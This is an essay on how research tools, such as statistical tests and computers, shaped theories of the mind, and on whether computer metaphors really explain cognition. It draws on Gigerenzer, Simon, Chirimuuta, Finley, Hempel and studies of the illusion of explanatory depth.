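A researcher who counted only hits would conclude that the liberal listener has better hearing, and one who counted correct answers would conclude the opposite. According to signal detection theory, the two listeners hear equally well. The liberal listener is just readier to say "yes", so she has more hits and more false alarms.

The theory also specifies where a listener ought to put her criterion. She should say "yes" when her sensation is more than β times as likely to come from a tone as from silence, where

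β = (silent trials ÷ tone trials) × (gain from a correct "no" + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (gain from a hit + cost of a miss)

If half the trials have a tone and every gain and cost is one dollar, β is 1, and she should put the criterion where the curves cross, as the cautious listener does. If a false alarm costs five dollars instead, β rises to 3. Her hearing is unchanged, with a d′ of 2, but her best criterion moves up to about 1.55, her hits fall to 67%, and her false alarms fall to 6%.

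The scheme Tanner and Swets used already existed in statistics. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had developed a method for deciding between two hypotheses when either decision might be wrong, and signal detection theory has the same mathematical form.

| Neyman–Pearson test (source) | Listening for a tone (target) |
|---|---|
| hypothesis that there is no effect | silence |
| hypothesis that there is an effect | a tone |
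| the data | the sensation on one trial |
| criterion chosen by weighing two kinds of error | the listener's criterion |
| accepting an effect that isn't there | false alarm |
| overlooking an effect that is there | miss |

Tanner openly acknowledged that his model came from statistics. In *Implications of Psychophysical Data* (1961), he called it "the general model of testing statistical hypotheses", and he later described the observer as a "Neyman-Pearson" detector. In some unpublished flowcharts, he drew a little statistician at work inside the brain.

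### A new kind of data

Psychologists who believed in thresholds had mostly recorded one kind of error. Tanner and Swets needed two, because calculating d′ requires a false-alarm rate. They also asked a new question, which was how an experimenter can move a person's criterion. Their theory cannot have come from existing data, since they admitted that it seemed inconsistent with most of those data. They responded by criticising the form of the data.

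The result is more than a change of vocabulary, because researchers can test the theory by varying the conditions. A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates isn't enough, since some d′ and some criterion will fit any pair. Ashby and Wenger report that in thousands of applications, making a signal stronger mostly changes d′, while changing the rewards mostly changes the criterion. Researchers can also plot hits against false alarms as the criterion moves. The resulting curves bend as the theory requires, though many are lopsided, which two bell curves of equal width can't explain.

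Tanner and Swets's history fits the discovery step only loosely. The vocabulary of hits and false alarms seems to come from wartime work on radar and sonar, where an operator had to decide whether a faint echo justified dropping a depth charge. Psychologists still call the plot of hits against false alarms the "receiver operating characteristic". According to Acoustics Today (2015), Tanner belonged to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, which studied how people detect weak signals against a noisy background. Swets and David Green carried the theory from there into psychology while they were graduate students. Tanner and Swets met the statistics among engineers who were already using it to describe detectors, and it was a short step to treating a person as a detector too. So they probably did not get the idea from analysing their own experiments, which is what Gigerenzer's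 account might lead one to expect.

Parts of the theory are also older than the tool. In *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860), Gustav Fechner treated a person's judgments as measurements with random error. Link (1994), in *Rediscovering the Past*, credits him with the first theory of this kind and describes the observer's bias towards one answer as a later embellishment. Ashby and Wenger trace the yes-or-no task back at least to Fechner. Gigerenzer had written only that, as far as he could tell, researchers did not commonly collect both kinds of error before the 1950s. The statistical tool seems to have added the criterion and the idea that people set it by weighing the consequences of errors.

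### Everyone an experimenter

Harold Kelley's theory of how people explain events, published in 1967, is a clearer case. He based it on the *analysis of variance*, a method developed by the statistician R. A. Fisher. Experimenters use it to compare the differences between groups with the variation inside each group, and they infer a cause if the differences are too large to be chance. Kelley proposed that ordinary people do much the same. Suppose Maria laughs at a comedian. If everyone else laughs at him too, and Maria seldom laughs at other comedians, an onlooker will think the comedian is funny. If Maria laughs at all comedians and nobody else laughs at this one, the onlooker will think she laughed because of something about her.

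By the time Kelley wrote, about 70% of experimental articles in psychology used analysis of variance. Other researchers cited work on his theory more than 900 times within a decade.

In earlier research on causes, Albert Michotte showed people moving dots and found that they saw one dot launch or chase another without needing to infer it. Jean Piaget distinguished 17 kinds of causality in children's thinking. Kelley's followers instead told participants how often various things had happened, because an analysis of variance needs repeated observations, and they studied only the kind of cause that analysis can detect. Gigerenzer calls such details the "fingerprints" of the tool. But the studies may differ partly because they examined different things. Seeing one dot strike another and explaining why Maria laughed are different tasks, and people may do them in different ways.

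### Habits that come with the tool

Gigerenzer's most original point is that when researchers turn a tool into a theory of the mind, they carry over their habits of using it as well as its mathematics. Psychologists use significance tests to reject hypotheses, and they trust the data. Nineteenth-century astronomers trusted the theory and used similar tests to reject observations that didn't fit it. Gigerenzer suggests that if Kelley had been a psychologist in their day, he would have described people as checking what they see against what they expect, a theory nearly the reverse of his own but with similar formulas.

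He finds a more harmful habit in research on how people judge probabilities. In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a cab has hit someone at night in a city where 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness who is right 80% of the time says the cab was Blue, and people are asked how likely it is that the witness is right. The probability that the cab was Blue and the witness identified it correctly is 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12. The probability that it was Green and the witness mistook it for Blue is 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17. By Bayes's theorem, the answer is 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.17), or about 41%. The median answer people gave was 80%, and Tversky and Kahneman called the difference an error.

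Gigerenzer objects that statisticians disagree about the answer. Someone who treats both colours as equally likely beforehand gets 80%, and the Neyman–Pearson approach gives anything from 28% to 82%, depending on how the witness's criterion shifted between the accident and the court's test of his eyesight. He blames the belief in a single correct answer on psychology textbooks, which combined Fisher's methods with Neyman and Pearson's without mentioning that the two camps had never agreed. His explanation is plausible but hard to establish. Tversky and Kahneman's answer comes from Bayes's theorem, which the textbooks did not teach as the standard method, and one can also prefer 41% simply because the problem states how many cabs of each colour there are.

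Questioning the habit led to a new experiment. When people say they are 100% certain of their answers to quiz questions, they are right only about 80% of the time, which psychologists called overconfidence. Gigerenzer and his colleagues suspected that the researchers were mixing two meanings of probability, a degree of belief in one answer and a frequency over many answers. They asked people to estimate how many of the last 50 questions they had got right. Between 80% and 90% of the participants did not overestimate their score, though they were still too confident about single answers.

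### Brunswik and Thurstone

If familiarity with a tool matters as much as Gigerenzer thinks, theories that describe the mind as a statistician should have failed before psychologists adopted statistics. He looked for such early theories and found two.

In the late 1930s Egon Brunswik, a psychologist at Berkeley, began using correlations to analyse his experiments on perception. In the early 1940s he proposed that perception works in the same way. People cannot observe an object's size or distance directly, so they infer it from uncertain cues, and Brunswik thought they do this by unconsciously working out how well each cue correlates with the actual size or distance. He called the perceiver an "intuitive statistician". The tool came first and the theory soon after, as the discovery step requires.

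Brunswik's colleagues mostly misunderstood or rejected his idea. Correlation was the tool of a rival group of psychologists, who studied differences between people, and experimenters looked down on it. Ernest Hilgard, replying to Brunswik in 1955, called it "an instrument of the devil". Fritz Heider suggested factor analysis, another of the rival group's tools, as a model of how people think about causes, and experimental psychologists ignored the suggestion. Kelley, who credited Heider with inspiring him, replaced factor analysis with the experimenters' own analysis of variance and succeeded.

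These episodes support the acceptance step, but Brunswik's is hard to interpret. Gigerenzer says that Brunswik came too early and with the wrong statistics, and either would be enough to explain the rejection. Brunswik also took several years to state his analogy clearly, which probably hurt its reception.

L. L. Thurstone, by contrast, had the mathematics without the analogy. In 1927 he published a model of how people compare two things, such as two weights. Each weight produces a sensation that varies from trial to trial, so the sensations form two overlapping bell curves. The model is mathematically very close to signal detection theory, but it includes no criterion and no weighing of the consequences of errors. Thurstone's randomness reflects what the experimenter doesn't know about the person, whereas in Tanner and Swets's theory it reflects what the person doesn't know about the world,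 which is why she needs statistics. Fifty years later the psychologist Duncan Luce found it hard to believe that Thurstone had shown no sign of seeing this step.

There are simpler explanations of why Thurstone did not include a decision criterion in his model. Neyman and Pearson published their first joint paper on testing hypotheses in 1928, a year after his model, so he could not have borrowed from it. His task also did not require a criterion, since a person judging which of two weights is heavier can just pick the one that feels heavier. These explanations apply less well to his followers, who had both the model and the Neyman–Pearson method for two decades and did not connect them.

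### From pins to logarithms

*Mind as Computer* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) extends the argument about statistics to the computer. Its history of the computer begins with a group of people.

In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony set out to calculate some 200,000 logarithms for the new metric system. He had been reading Adam Smith's account of a pin factory, where each worker performs one small step, and he decided to "manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins". Daston, in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, describes how he arranged the work. A few distinguished mathematicians chose the general formulas, and seven or eight others turned these into numerical instructions. Below them, 70 or 80 people who knew only elementary arithmetic did the additions and subtractions, each doing about a thousand a day.

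Unskilled workers could do this using the method of differences. The differences between the successive square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 are 3, 5, 7 and 9, which increase by 2 each time. To find the next square, a worker adds 2 to 9 to get 11, then adds 11 to 25 to get 36. He doesn't have to multiply or know what a square is. Logarithms are less regular, but over short ranges, a formula whose values can be calculated this way approximates them closely enough.

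The English mathematician Charles Babbage concluded that if people could do the sums without understanding them, a machine could do the sums too. His Difference Engine was meant to take over the work of Prony's lowest tier. Green (2001), in *Charles Babbage, the Analytical Engine, and the Possibility of a 19th-Century Cognitive Science*, adds that Babbage had been finding errors in printed astronomical tables and wanted a machine that would make none. The workforce was therefore one of several inspirations. For his later Analytical Engine, Babbage borrowed punched cards from the automatic loom and called two of the parts the "mill" and the "store", terms from the textile industry.

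Babbage designed a general-purpose computer, but he did not propose that the mind is one. Lady Byron, who saw part of the Difference Engine at his house in 1833, called it "the thinking machine (for so it seems)". Babbage seems to have avoided saying any such thing. Green suggests that he had religious reasons, and that a reputation for materialism would have ruined him in early Victorian England. If Gigerenzer's thesis is right, another reason may be that Babbage never finished either engine and no scientist ever worked with one.

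Prony's success also made calculation look less like thinking. Enlightenment philosophers had admired people who excelled at calculation as great minds. Calculation lost its prestige once unskilled workers, and later machines, could do it, and the first intelligence test, from 1905, included no calculation. Gigerenzer (2015) argues in *Computers* that a machine that only calculated would never have become a model of human thought. Researchers first had to see that the positions of a computer's switches could stand for words or ideas as well as numbers.

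### Neurons in a computer design

Ideas also travelled from theories of the brain to computers. In 1943, before anyone had built a computer that stored its own program, Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts published *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. In their drastically simplified model, a neuron either fires or does not, and it fires if enough of its inputs fired a moment earlier and none of those was inhibitory. A neuron with two inputs computes "A and B" if it needs both to have fired, and "A or B" if either is enough. McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of such neurons can carry out complicated logical operations.

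John von Neumann's *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945) became the most influential early description of a stored-program computer. Citing McCulloch and Pitts, it described the machine's switching elements as simplified neurons and noted that vacuum tubes could imitate them. It also compared the machine's input and output with sensory and motor nerves. The neurons let von Neumann describe the machine's logic without going into its electronics. It is less clear how much they changed the machine itself, which the engineers J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly were already planning.

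Influence ran in both directions between computers and theories of the brain. Two researchers had described the brain as a network of logical switches before they had a computer to copy. Engineers then built machines that von Neumann had described in terms of neurons. Later scientists found that these machines resembled brains, but some of that resemblance came from von Neumann's description.

### Simon learns to program

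Von Neumann compared the computer with the brain. The social scientist Herbert Simon compared programs with thinking and did not care what the computer or the brain was made of, though he denied that he was using a metaphor. In the summer of 1954 he learned to program the 701, IBM's first stored-program computer, and later that summer he began to think of both people and computers as systems that manipulate symbols. In *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein treat this as a clear case of the discovery step, and they quote letters in which Simon largely agrees.

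Simon and his colleague Allen Newell developed the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems by trial and error. It compared its current position with its goal and chose steps that would reduce the difference. In the first trial run, Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students took the place of the machine, each acting as one subroutine. Simon had unknowingly set up a small version of Prony's workshop, and he was delighted when Gigerenzer and Goldstein pointed this out many years later.

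Researchers soon attributed features of the computer to the mind. Computers of the time performed one operation at a time, and Simon later wrote that it had been "natural to hypothesize the same seriality in human beings". He built this assumption into a program that simulated learning. The kind of evidence researchers used also changed, as it had with signal detection theory. Newell and Simon studied individuals who thought aloud while solving problems, rather than comparing averages from large groups of students, and checked whether a program went through similar steps. That method had precedents in German psychology, as Simon insisted, but describing the steps in the language of programming was new.

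Most psychologists were slow to follow. In 1957 Simon wrongly predicted that by 1967 psychologists would write most of their theories as programs, or as statements about programs. He and his colleagues at Carnegie-Mellon had money for computer simulation from about 1961, but most of the younger psychologists they approached there stayed as close to behaviourism as they dared.

Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies looked more promising, because its co-founder George Miller championed the new psychology. The center's computer ran for an average of 83 hours a week in 1965–66, but 56 of those hours went on debugging and maintenance. *Programmanship*, a technical report written at the center in 1966, was about how to get the better of a computer "without actually ripping out its wires". Researchers there used the machine to run experiments, but as late as 1969 they were not using it to simulate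 thinking.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that the idea caught on widely only when psychologists had their own computers. Apple sold its first complete personal computers in 1977, and IBM followed in 1981. Simon found this explanation convincing. In 1979 he had already attributed the delay to psychologists' unfamiliarity with computers and the shortage of machines and software on most campuses.

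### Simon's objection

Simon liked the thesis but thought his correspondents had made it too one-sided. He wrote that earlier writers had treated theory as the first cause of discovery, and that putting tools in its place would repeat the mistake: "Down with first causes!" Data matter too, and so do the questions researchers bring to a new tool.

Simon's own career was his best example. Before 1954 he had spent years studying how people in organisations make decisions, and he already thought of them as processing information. He believed that only someone with that interest could have seen the computer as a way to model thought. Many engineers and mathematicians understood the machines better than Simon but did not see this use for them. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of artificial intelligence, did see it, but they modelled thinking on formal logic, while Simon and Newell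 used rules of thumb. The two pairs used the same tool but arrived at different theories because they brought different ideas to it.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein accepted the point, and now describe tools, data and theories as influencing one another in a spiral. This account is more accurate than one that runs straight from tool to theory, but it is harder to refute, because almost any history of a discovery will contain some tools, data and earlier ideas.

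### How good is the evidence?

The discovery step has better support. Signal detection theory has the same form as a Neyman–Pearson test, including the two kinds of error, and Tanner said so. Kelley named the analysis of variance as his model. Simon explained that he assumed people think serially because computers worked that way. Data about hearing, laughter or problem-solving seem unlikely to have led all these researchers to the procedures they or their colleagues already used.

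Gigerenzer (2020), in *How to Explain Behavior?*, adds examples from other fields. Factor analysis encouraged psychologists to think of personality as made up of factors, and physiologists who worked with electric current came to speak of "nerve current" and "muscle current". In his longest example, astronomers used the bell curve to describe errors in measuring a star's position. In the nineteenth century Adolphe Quetelet applied the same curve to society, treating the average person as the true value and everyone else as an error. Physicists then reasoned that gas molecules might resemble Quetelet's citizens, unpredictable individually but regular in large numbers. However, the examples here are all tools that became theories, and they leave out others that psychologists used every day, such as questionnaires and reaction-time clocks. Without a count of the tools that inspired no theories,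 nobody can say how strong the tendency is.

The evidence for the acceptance step is weaker. For the period before statistics became routine, Gigerenzer knew of only one case of each kind, Brunswik's and Thurstone's, and both have other explanations. The dates for the computer also fit less closely than they seem to. Simon estimated that the number of researchers in the new psychology at Carnegie-Mellon doubled or tripled between about 1973 and 1979, but Apple computers were not on sale for more than half of that time. Gentner and Grudin, whose sample of *Psychological Review* ended in 1975, found that computer metaphors already dominated the other metaphors based on systems. They gave no separate count for computers, and authors in a leading theoretical journal may be ahead of their profession. Still, at least some psychologists were describing the mind as a computer well before they had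 one on their desks.

The decline of behaviourism offers a rival explanation of the timing. While behaviourism dominated American psychology, any theory of hidden mental processes faced resistance, whatever tool it came from. Its decline in the 1950s and 1960s would have helped both statistical and computational theories, and Gigerenzer thinks the linguist Noam Chomsky's attack on it in 1959 may have done more damage than any experiment. Psychologists may also have accepted the new theories because they worked. Gigerenzer suggests that the computer did better than the hologram as a model of the mind partly because psychologists used computers and not holograms. Another possible reason is that computers, unlike holograms, can prove theorems.

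Familiarity with the tool, the decline of behaviourism and the theory's own success would each explain why the theory caught on in the same decades, so the dates alone cannot distinguish between them. Comparing countries or branches of psychology that adopted the same tool at different times would help. If Gigerenzer is right, the theory should have caught on later wherever the tool arrived later, even among psychologists who had long since given up behaviourism and had read the same experiments.

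## Why does the dominant technology seem to explain things?

Gigerenzer's history is about researchers who used statistics or computers at work. But people who have never run a significance test or written a program also feel they learn something when they hear that the brain is a computer, and sometimes they do. A working machine can show how a puzzling ability is possible, and scientists can borrow the mathematics engineers use to design it. A machine can also be so familiar that people stop asking questions about whatever they compare with it.

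### A machine with nobody inside

An explanation of thinking fails if it relies on a smaller thinker in the head, such as the operator of a telephone exchange. A cash register can be explained without one, at least when it comes to addition. The neuroscientist David Marr used a cash register in *Vision* (1982) to introduce his method for studying sight, as the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2022) describes in *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*. Marr asked what the register does and why, how it represents numbers and by what procedure it adds them, and what physical parts carry out that procedure. The answers explain how the register produces a total without mentioning anyone who understands arithmetic.

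This is real understanding, but it is easy to overstate. The register shows that addition doesn't require a mind, but not how people add. Marr stressed that different procedures can perform the same task and that different materials can carry out the same procedure. A mechanical register, a calculator and a schoolchild may reach the same total in different ways. To show that people use the machine's procedure, a researcher needs other evidence, such as similar mistakes or intermediate steps. Newell and Simon therefore compared their programs with what people said while solving problems.

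In *The Details Might Just Matter*, a summary of part of her book *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), Chirimuuta argues that researchers can use a machine to explain an animal's ability only if the machine performs a similar task and they know how it does so. Neuroscientists have explained object recognition this way, using artificial neural networks that learn to match images with the right words. She argues that consciousness meets neither condition, because current computers are not conscious and computer scientists cannot say how to make one that is.

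Even when a machine performs a task, researchers may not know how. The designer of a cash register can say what every part is for, but a large neural network acquires its abilities through a huge number of small adjustments during training, and its makers cannot easily say which adjustments produced a given answer. Chirimuuta infers that as machines become more like organisms, they may become less useful for explaining them. The philosopher Daniel Burnston, in a 2024 review titled *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted*, objects that she assumes such networks are unintelligible, even though researchers have made many attempts to find simpler descriptions of them. If those attempts succeed, the networks could then help to explain the brain.

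### Ready-made parts and mathematics

A psychologist who compares the mind with a computer can use a list of parts that engineers have already worked out. A computer has a small working memory for its current task, a larger long-term store, and a processor that fetches and carries out instructions. Psychologists have matched these to short-term memory, long-term memory and the control of attention and decisions. They can then ask how much short-term memory holds, or how items pass from it to long-term memory. Burnston adds that describing the brain as a computer lets neuroscientists apply formal mathematics to its activity.

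Borrowed words can lead people to false inferences. In *Embodied Cognition and the Grip of Computational Metaphors*, the philosopher Kate Finley (2025) discusses "encoding", psychologists' term for forming memories. A computer encodes the letter A as 01000001 and can recover the letter exactly from those digits. Neuroscientists also use "neural code" for the pattern of activity that a sight or sound produces in nerve cells. This pattern corresponds only approximately to the sight or sound, which can be only approximately reconstructed from it. Someone who understands "encode" in the computing sense may therefore expect memories to be more exact than they are.

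In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), the philosopher Carl Hempel distinguished useful vocabulary from empty vocabulary by comparing gravity with the "vital force" that some biologists invoked to explain how organisms develop and repair themselves. Nobody can observe either force directly, but Newton's theory lets us calculate how strongly the sun and the other planets pull on a given planet, and how its motion will change as a result. The biologists had no law for predicting when a vital force would act or how far it could make up for an injury, so Hempel concluded that their account only seemed to be an explanation.

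By this test, much of a technology's value lies in the laws and procedures engineers have worked out for it. Signal detection theory passes because it predicts how a listener's false alarms will change when the rewards change. "My brain is out of bandwidth" fails unless the speaker can say what the limit is and what happens when someone exceeds it. Most uses of computing vocabulary in psychology probably fall between these two.

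### Permission to leave things out

In *Your Brain Is Like a Computer* (2021), Chirimuuta argues that comparing the brain to a computer appeals to neuroscientists mainly because it helps them decide what to leave out. No scientist can study everything in the brain at once. It contains billions of nerve cells, no two exactly alike, and they keep changing. They work among other kinds of cell, surrounded by chemicals, inside a body that has to eat and sleep.

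Her argument starts from how people design computers. A programmer can write in a high-level language such as Python without knowing how the machine translates it into processor instructions, and without thinking about the power supply or the fan. Engineers deliberately keep these things separate. Neuroscientists who compare the brain with a computer similarly treat some features of nerve tissue as processing information and the rest as "mere metabolic support", which keeps the cells alive but contributes nothing to thought. They can then leave this support out of their models. A typical artificial neural network represents each nerve cell as a point without anatomy, and learning as changes in the strength of the connections between points.

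This simplification lets researchers switch off one unit of a network and observe the result, which is seldom possible with one cell in a living person. Physicists and engineers also leave out details with good reason. Chirimuuta points out that aircraft designers treat air as a continuous fluid and ignore its molecules, but she doubts that neuroscientists have equally good grounds for ignoring the details of cells.

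The best general argument that organisms, like machines, are built from fairly independent parts comes from Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon imagines two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. An unfinished assembly falls apart whenever its maker has to put it down, and there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time he adds a part. One watchmaker must fit all 1,000 parts in one go, so he finishes only about four attempts in 100,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004). The other builds stable groups of ten parts and later joins them, and he finishes about 90% of the groups he starts. Simon reasoned that evolution would hardly ever produce complex organisms unless it too combined stable, fairly independent parts. If he is right, scientists can study each part by itself, and can ignore most of what goes on inside it when they study how the parts work together.

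The comparison between evolution and a watchmaker is the weak point. In evolution, an existing part often takes on a new use while keeping its old one, so a single structure may do several jobs and interact with many others. Chirimuuta cites the philosophers William Bechtel and Leonardo Bich, who argue that this process is more likely to produce a tangle of connections between levels than a neat hierarchy. For example, scientists long thought that glial cells, which are very numerous in the brain and do not fire as nerve cells do, only provided metabolic support. This now appears to be wrong, and nobody has found an easy way to add these cells to computational theories.

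Some omitted details may not matter. In *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, the philosopher Carrie Figdor notes that a tourist map leaves out most of a town and still shows correctly where the landmarks are. She asks which of the omitted biological features matter for consciousness and understanding, and why. Chirimuuta replies with the parable of the man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Researchers may likewise be looking to computing because it is the best tool they have had, while the explanation of consciousness may lie elsewhere. This is a reason to look beyond computing, but it doesn't identify which omitted features matter.

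Mark Sprevak, in *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*, agrees that computational models simplify the brain, but he denies that this makes them mere analogies. Whether a particular simplification is safe is mostly a question for experiment. If researchers alter the glial cells in a brain region and the animal's memory changes in a way that a model of nerve cells alone cannot predict, that model has left out something relevant to memory. If nothing changes, they have some reason to keep ignoring glial cells when they model memory. Comparing the brain to a computer suggests which processes count as thinking and which only keep the brain running, but it is not evidence that this division is correct. Burnston adds that the division can change. Neuroscientists now count continuously changing patterns of activity as computation, even though these look little like the step-by-step operations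 of a digital computer.

### Explaining the strange by the familiar

In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote that an explanation breaks a situation down into things so familiar that we take them for granted and stop being curious. For example, a gas becomes less puzzling when we picture it as tiny billiard balls. On this view, comparing the mind to a computer would explain it better today than in 1950 simply because more people own computers.

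Hempel rejected Bridgman's view. Scientists put great effort into explaining familiar things, such as tides, thunder and the likeness between parents and children. Even the darkness of the night sky, an extremely familiar fact, has a very unfamiliar explanation. In 1826 the astronomer Heinrich Olbers argued that in an unchanging universe filled roughly evenly with stars, the whole sky should be enormously bright and should heat the earth to more than 10,000 degrees Fahrenheit. Hempel answered that the universe is expanding, which greatly weakens the light that reaches us from very distant stars. Cosmologists now put more weight on the finite age of the universe, since light from the most distant regions has not had time to reach us.

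In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, the philosopher Michael Friedman (1974) noted that physicists use electromagnetic waves to explain the reflection of light, though the waves are much less familiar than reflections. If Bridgman were right, most of modern physics would explain nothing. Friedman also pointed out that people are familiar with radios, televisions and refrigerators, but few understand why they behave as they do.

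Familiarity isn't enough for an explanation either. Hempel's example is a theory of telepathy in which separate minds join in a common subconscious, like islands connected under the sea. The picture is easy to grasp and may satisfy a curious person, but it gives no reason to expect telepathy and no indication of when it would happen.

Friedman himself proposed that science gives understanding by unifying. Wesley Salmon (1990) credits him as apparently the first philosopher to state this idea clearly. A theory that accounts for many separate facts with a few principles leaves us with fewer facts that we simply have to accept. By this standard, whether or not anyone owns a computer, comparing minds to computers would explain something if the same few principles accounted for, say, how people remember, what they forget and how long recall takes.

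Familiarity still has a practical use, because it lets people draw inferences quickly, whether or not the inferences are true. The students in Gentner and Gentner's experiments could reason about electricity by comparing it to water or crowds because they already knew how water and crowds behave. But a comparison only helps in this way if people know how its source works, and many people who compare the mind with a computer probably don't know how computers work.

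### How well do people understand their machines?

In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people understand everyday devices. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the effect they found, describes the procedure.

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
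2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items and rated their understanding again.
4. They answered a question about each of the four that they could get right only if they understood the mechanism.
5. They read an expert's explanation and gave further ratings.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to write explanations than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for the workings of devices than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as the capitals of countries. Other researchers have found the illusion in children and in experts.

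One likely cause is that people confuse using a device with understanding it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who is trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker and asks "How does this work?" She wants to know which buttons to press, and an explanation of short-range radio waves would not help her. After connecting the phone a few times, she may feel that she knows how it works.

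The drop in ratings may reflect more than what people discover about the item they have just explained. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers and colleagues (2023) report that trying to explain one phenomenon also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand unrelated ones. Failing to explain how a zip works may make people more modest about their understanding in general.

Scientists may have the same problem. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) describes laypeople's explanations as coarse and full of gaps, and notes recent views that scientists' explanations may not be so different. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) argue that a mathematical model that predicts well strengthens the illusion of understanding, because people mistake accurate prediction for knowledge of causes. In the 1690s, Isaac Newton correctly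 calculated which of three dice outcomes was most likely, but the reason he gave in words was wrong and would have produced wrong answers to slightly different problems.

Daniel Heck (2026) replies in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that formal models are well suited to exposing such illusions. The two positions are compatible. Writing a model makes a scientist spell out each step, much as Rozenblit and Keil's participants had to, and she may find that she cannot. But once the model predicts well, she may stop looking for gaps in her understanding.

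These studies suggest how a comparison with a computer could mislead someone. A person who overestimates how well she understands her laptop, and then hears that her memory works like its disk, may come to overestimate how well she understands her memory too. The experiments asked people about zips and can openers, but did not test whether overconfidence about a device carries over to something the device is used to explain.

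### Can computing vocabulary bias the choice between theories?

Finley argues that the language of computing not only gives people false confidence but also makes them favour some theories of the mind over others. Her main example is the dispute between classical computationalism and *embodied cognition*. According to the classical view, thinking operates on abstract symbols, and the senses only supply the information from which the mind forms them. Supporters of embodied cognition hold that the body and senses take a direct part in thinking, so that someone thinking about an apple, for instance, partly reuses the brain areas that were active when they saw and tasted apples.

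Finley's argument relies on research into metaphors for other subjects. If people constantly hear the brain described in computing terms, they may come to think of it as a kind of computer. Further computing metaphors will then come to mind easily, while comparisons with a muscle or a garden will seem forced. Literal statements that fit the computer metaphor will also be easier to understand, and people will think the evidence convinced them.

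Finley's best example of a metaphor that gets in the way of a literal statement comes from a 2015 study by Kai Niebert and Harald Gropengiesser. Their students learned about myelin, the fatty layer around many nerve fibres, by thinking of it as a container. They readily understood that myelin protects the nerve, but had more trouble understanding that it affects the speed of signals. One student said, "I cannot imagine how myelin affects the traveling time of signals", reasoning that the signal has to travel the same distance with or without a container. Finley mentions no comparison group that learned with a different metaphor, so signal speed may just be the harder topic.

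Even opponents of the classical view use the vocabulary of computing. Finley quotes a chapter by Lawrence Barsalou, a leading advocate of embodied cognition, who writes of "online" interaction, "offline processing", "streams" of input, the "architecture" of a system and the "encoding" of memories. This shows how hard such words are to avoid. It is weaker evidence that they bias people, because Barsalou used them while arguing for the theory they supposedly make less plausible. Either they did not influence him much or other reasons outweighed their influence.

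Finley also cites the philosopher Tim van Gelder, who observed that one of the most influential arguments for the computational view is that there is no alternative, known as the "what else could it be?" argument. She quotes critics who wrote in 2016 that embodied cognition offers "no scientifically valuable insight" into most classic findings about the mind. She reads this as a failure of imagination that computing metaphors may have helped to cause, but the critics may just as well have examined the theory and found that it predicted too little.

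She admits that there is hardly any direct research on the effects of computing metaphors, and she does not claim that they are the main reason people resist embodied cognition. A survey showing that computationalists use more computing words would not show that the words influence their views, because people may choose words to suit a theory they already hold. Researchers would need to assign the words at random. They could give psychologists and neuroscientists the same findings and the same two theories, but describe the findings to half of them in computing terms ("the brain encodes and retrieves the event") and to the others in plainer terms ("the person forms a memory and later recalls it"). If the first group rated the computational theory higher, the wording would have caused the difference. The two versions would have to make the same factual claims, which is difficult when a word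 like "encode" may already assume part of a theory.

Finley adds that embodied cognition can explain why people resist it, and that this counts in its favor. This is the least convincing part of her case, because psychologists who think the mind works on abstract symbols could explain that resistance just as well. They also accept that familiar ideas come to mind more easily than unfamiliar ones.

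### Do machines change ideas, or ideas machines?

The nineteenth-century physicist Lord Kelvin said that the test of whether we understand a subject in physics is whether we can make a mechanical model of it. Physicists gave up this standard for explanation when quantum theory succeeded without meeting it. Friedman discusses a view, which he finds most clearly in the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, that every scientific tradition has its own ideals of what is natural and needs no explanation. Friedman agrees that scientists' ideas of what is intelligible have changed, but he hopes to find a sense of "explanation" in which Newton, Maxwell, Einstein and Bohr all provided explanations.

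J. David Bolter connected such changes with technology in *Turing's Man* (1984). He called a technology *defining* if the people of an age use it as a metaphor, model or symbol in their science, philosophy and literature. A technology can be vital to an economy without being defining. For ancient Greece Bolter chose crafts such as spinning and pottery. Plato has the heavens turn on a spindle in the *Republic*, and in the *Timaeus* a craftsman makes the world. For early modern Europe Bolter chose the clock. For his own time he chose the computer, which encourages people to see themselves as processors of information.

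Bolter compared a defining technology to a magnifying glass because he thought it gathers and focuses a culture's scattered ideas rather than creating them. This is more cautious than saying that the clock caused the mechanical philosophy, but harder to test. If we identify an age's defining technology by the metaphors people used, we cannot then use the technology to explain why they chose those metaphors. In Gentner and Grudin's count, psychologists in the early telephone age seldom compared the mind with machines, which is also a problem for Bolter's idea.

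The historian of technology Otto Mayr argued in *Authority, Liberty and Automatic Machinery in Early Modern Europe* (1986) that writers on the Continent admired the clock as an image of good order, while writers in Britain became less enthusiastic about it. In a clock, one weight or spring drives all the wheels, and each wheel moves as the clockmaker planned, so the image appealed to people who believed in a strong central ruler. British writers increasingly preferred images of balance, such as the balance of power between states or between king and parliament.

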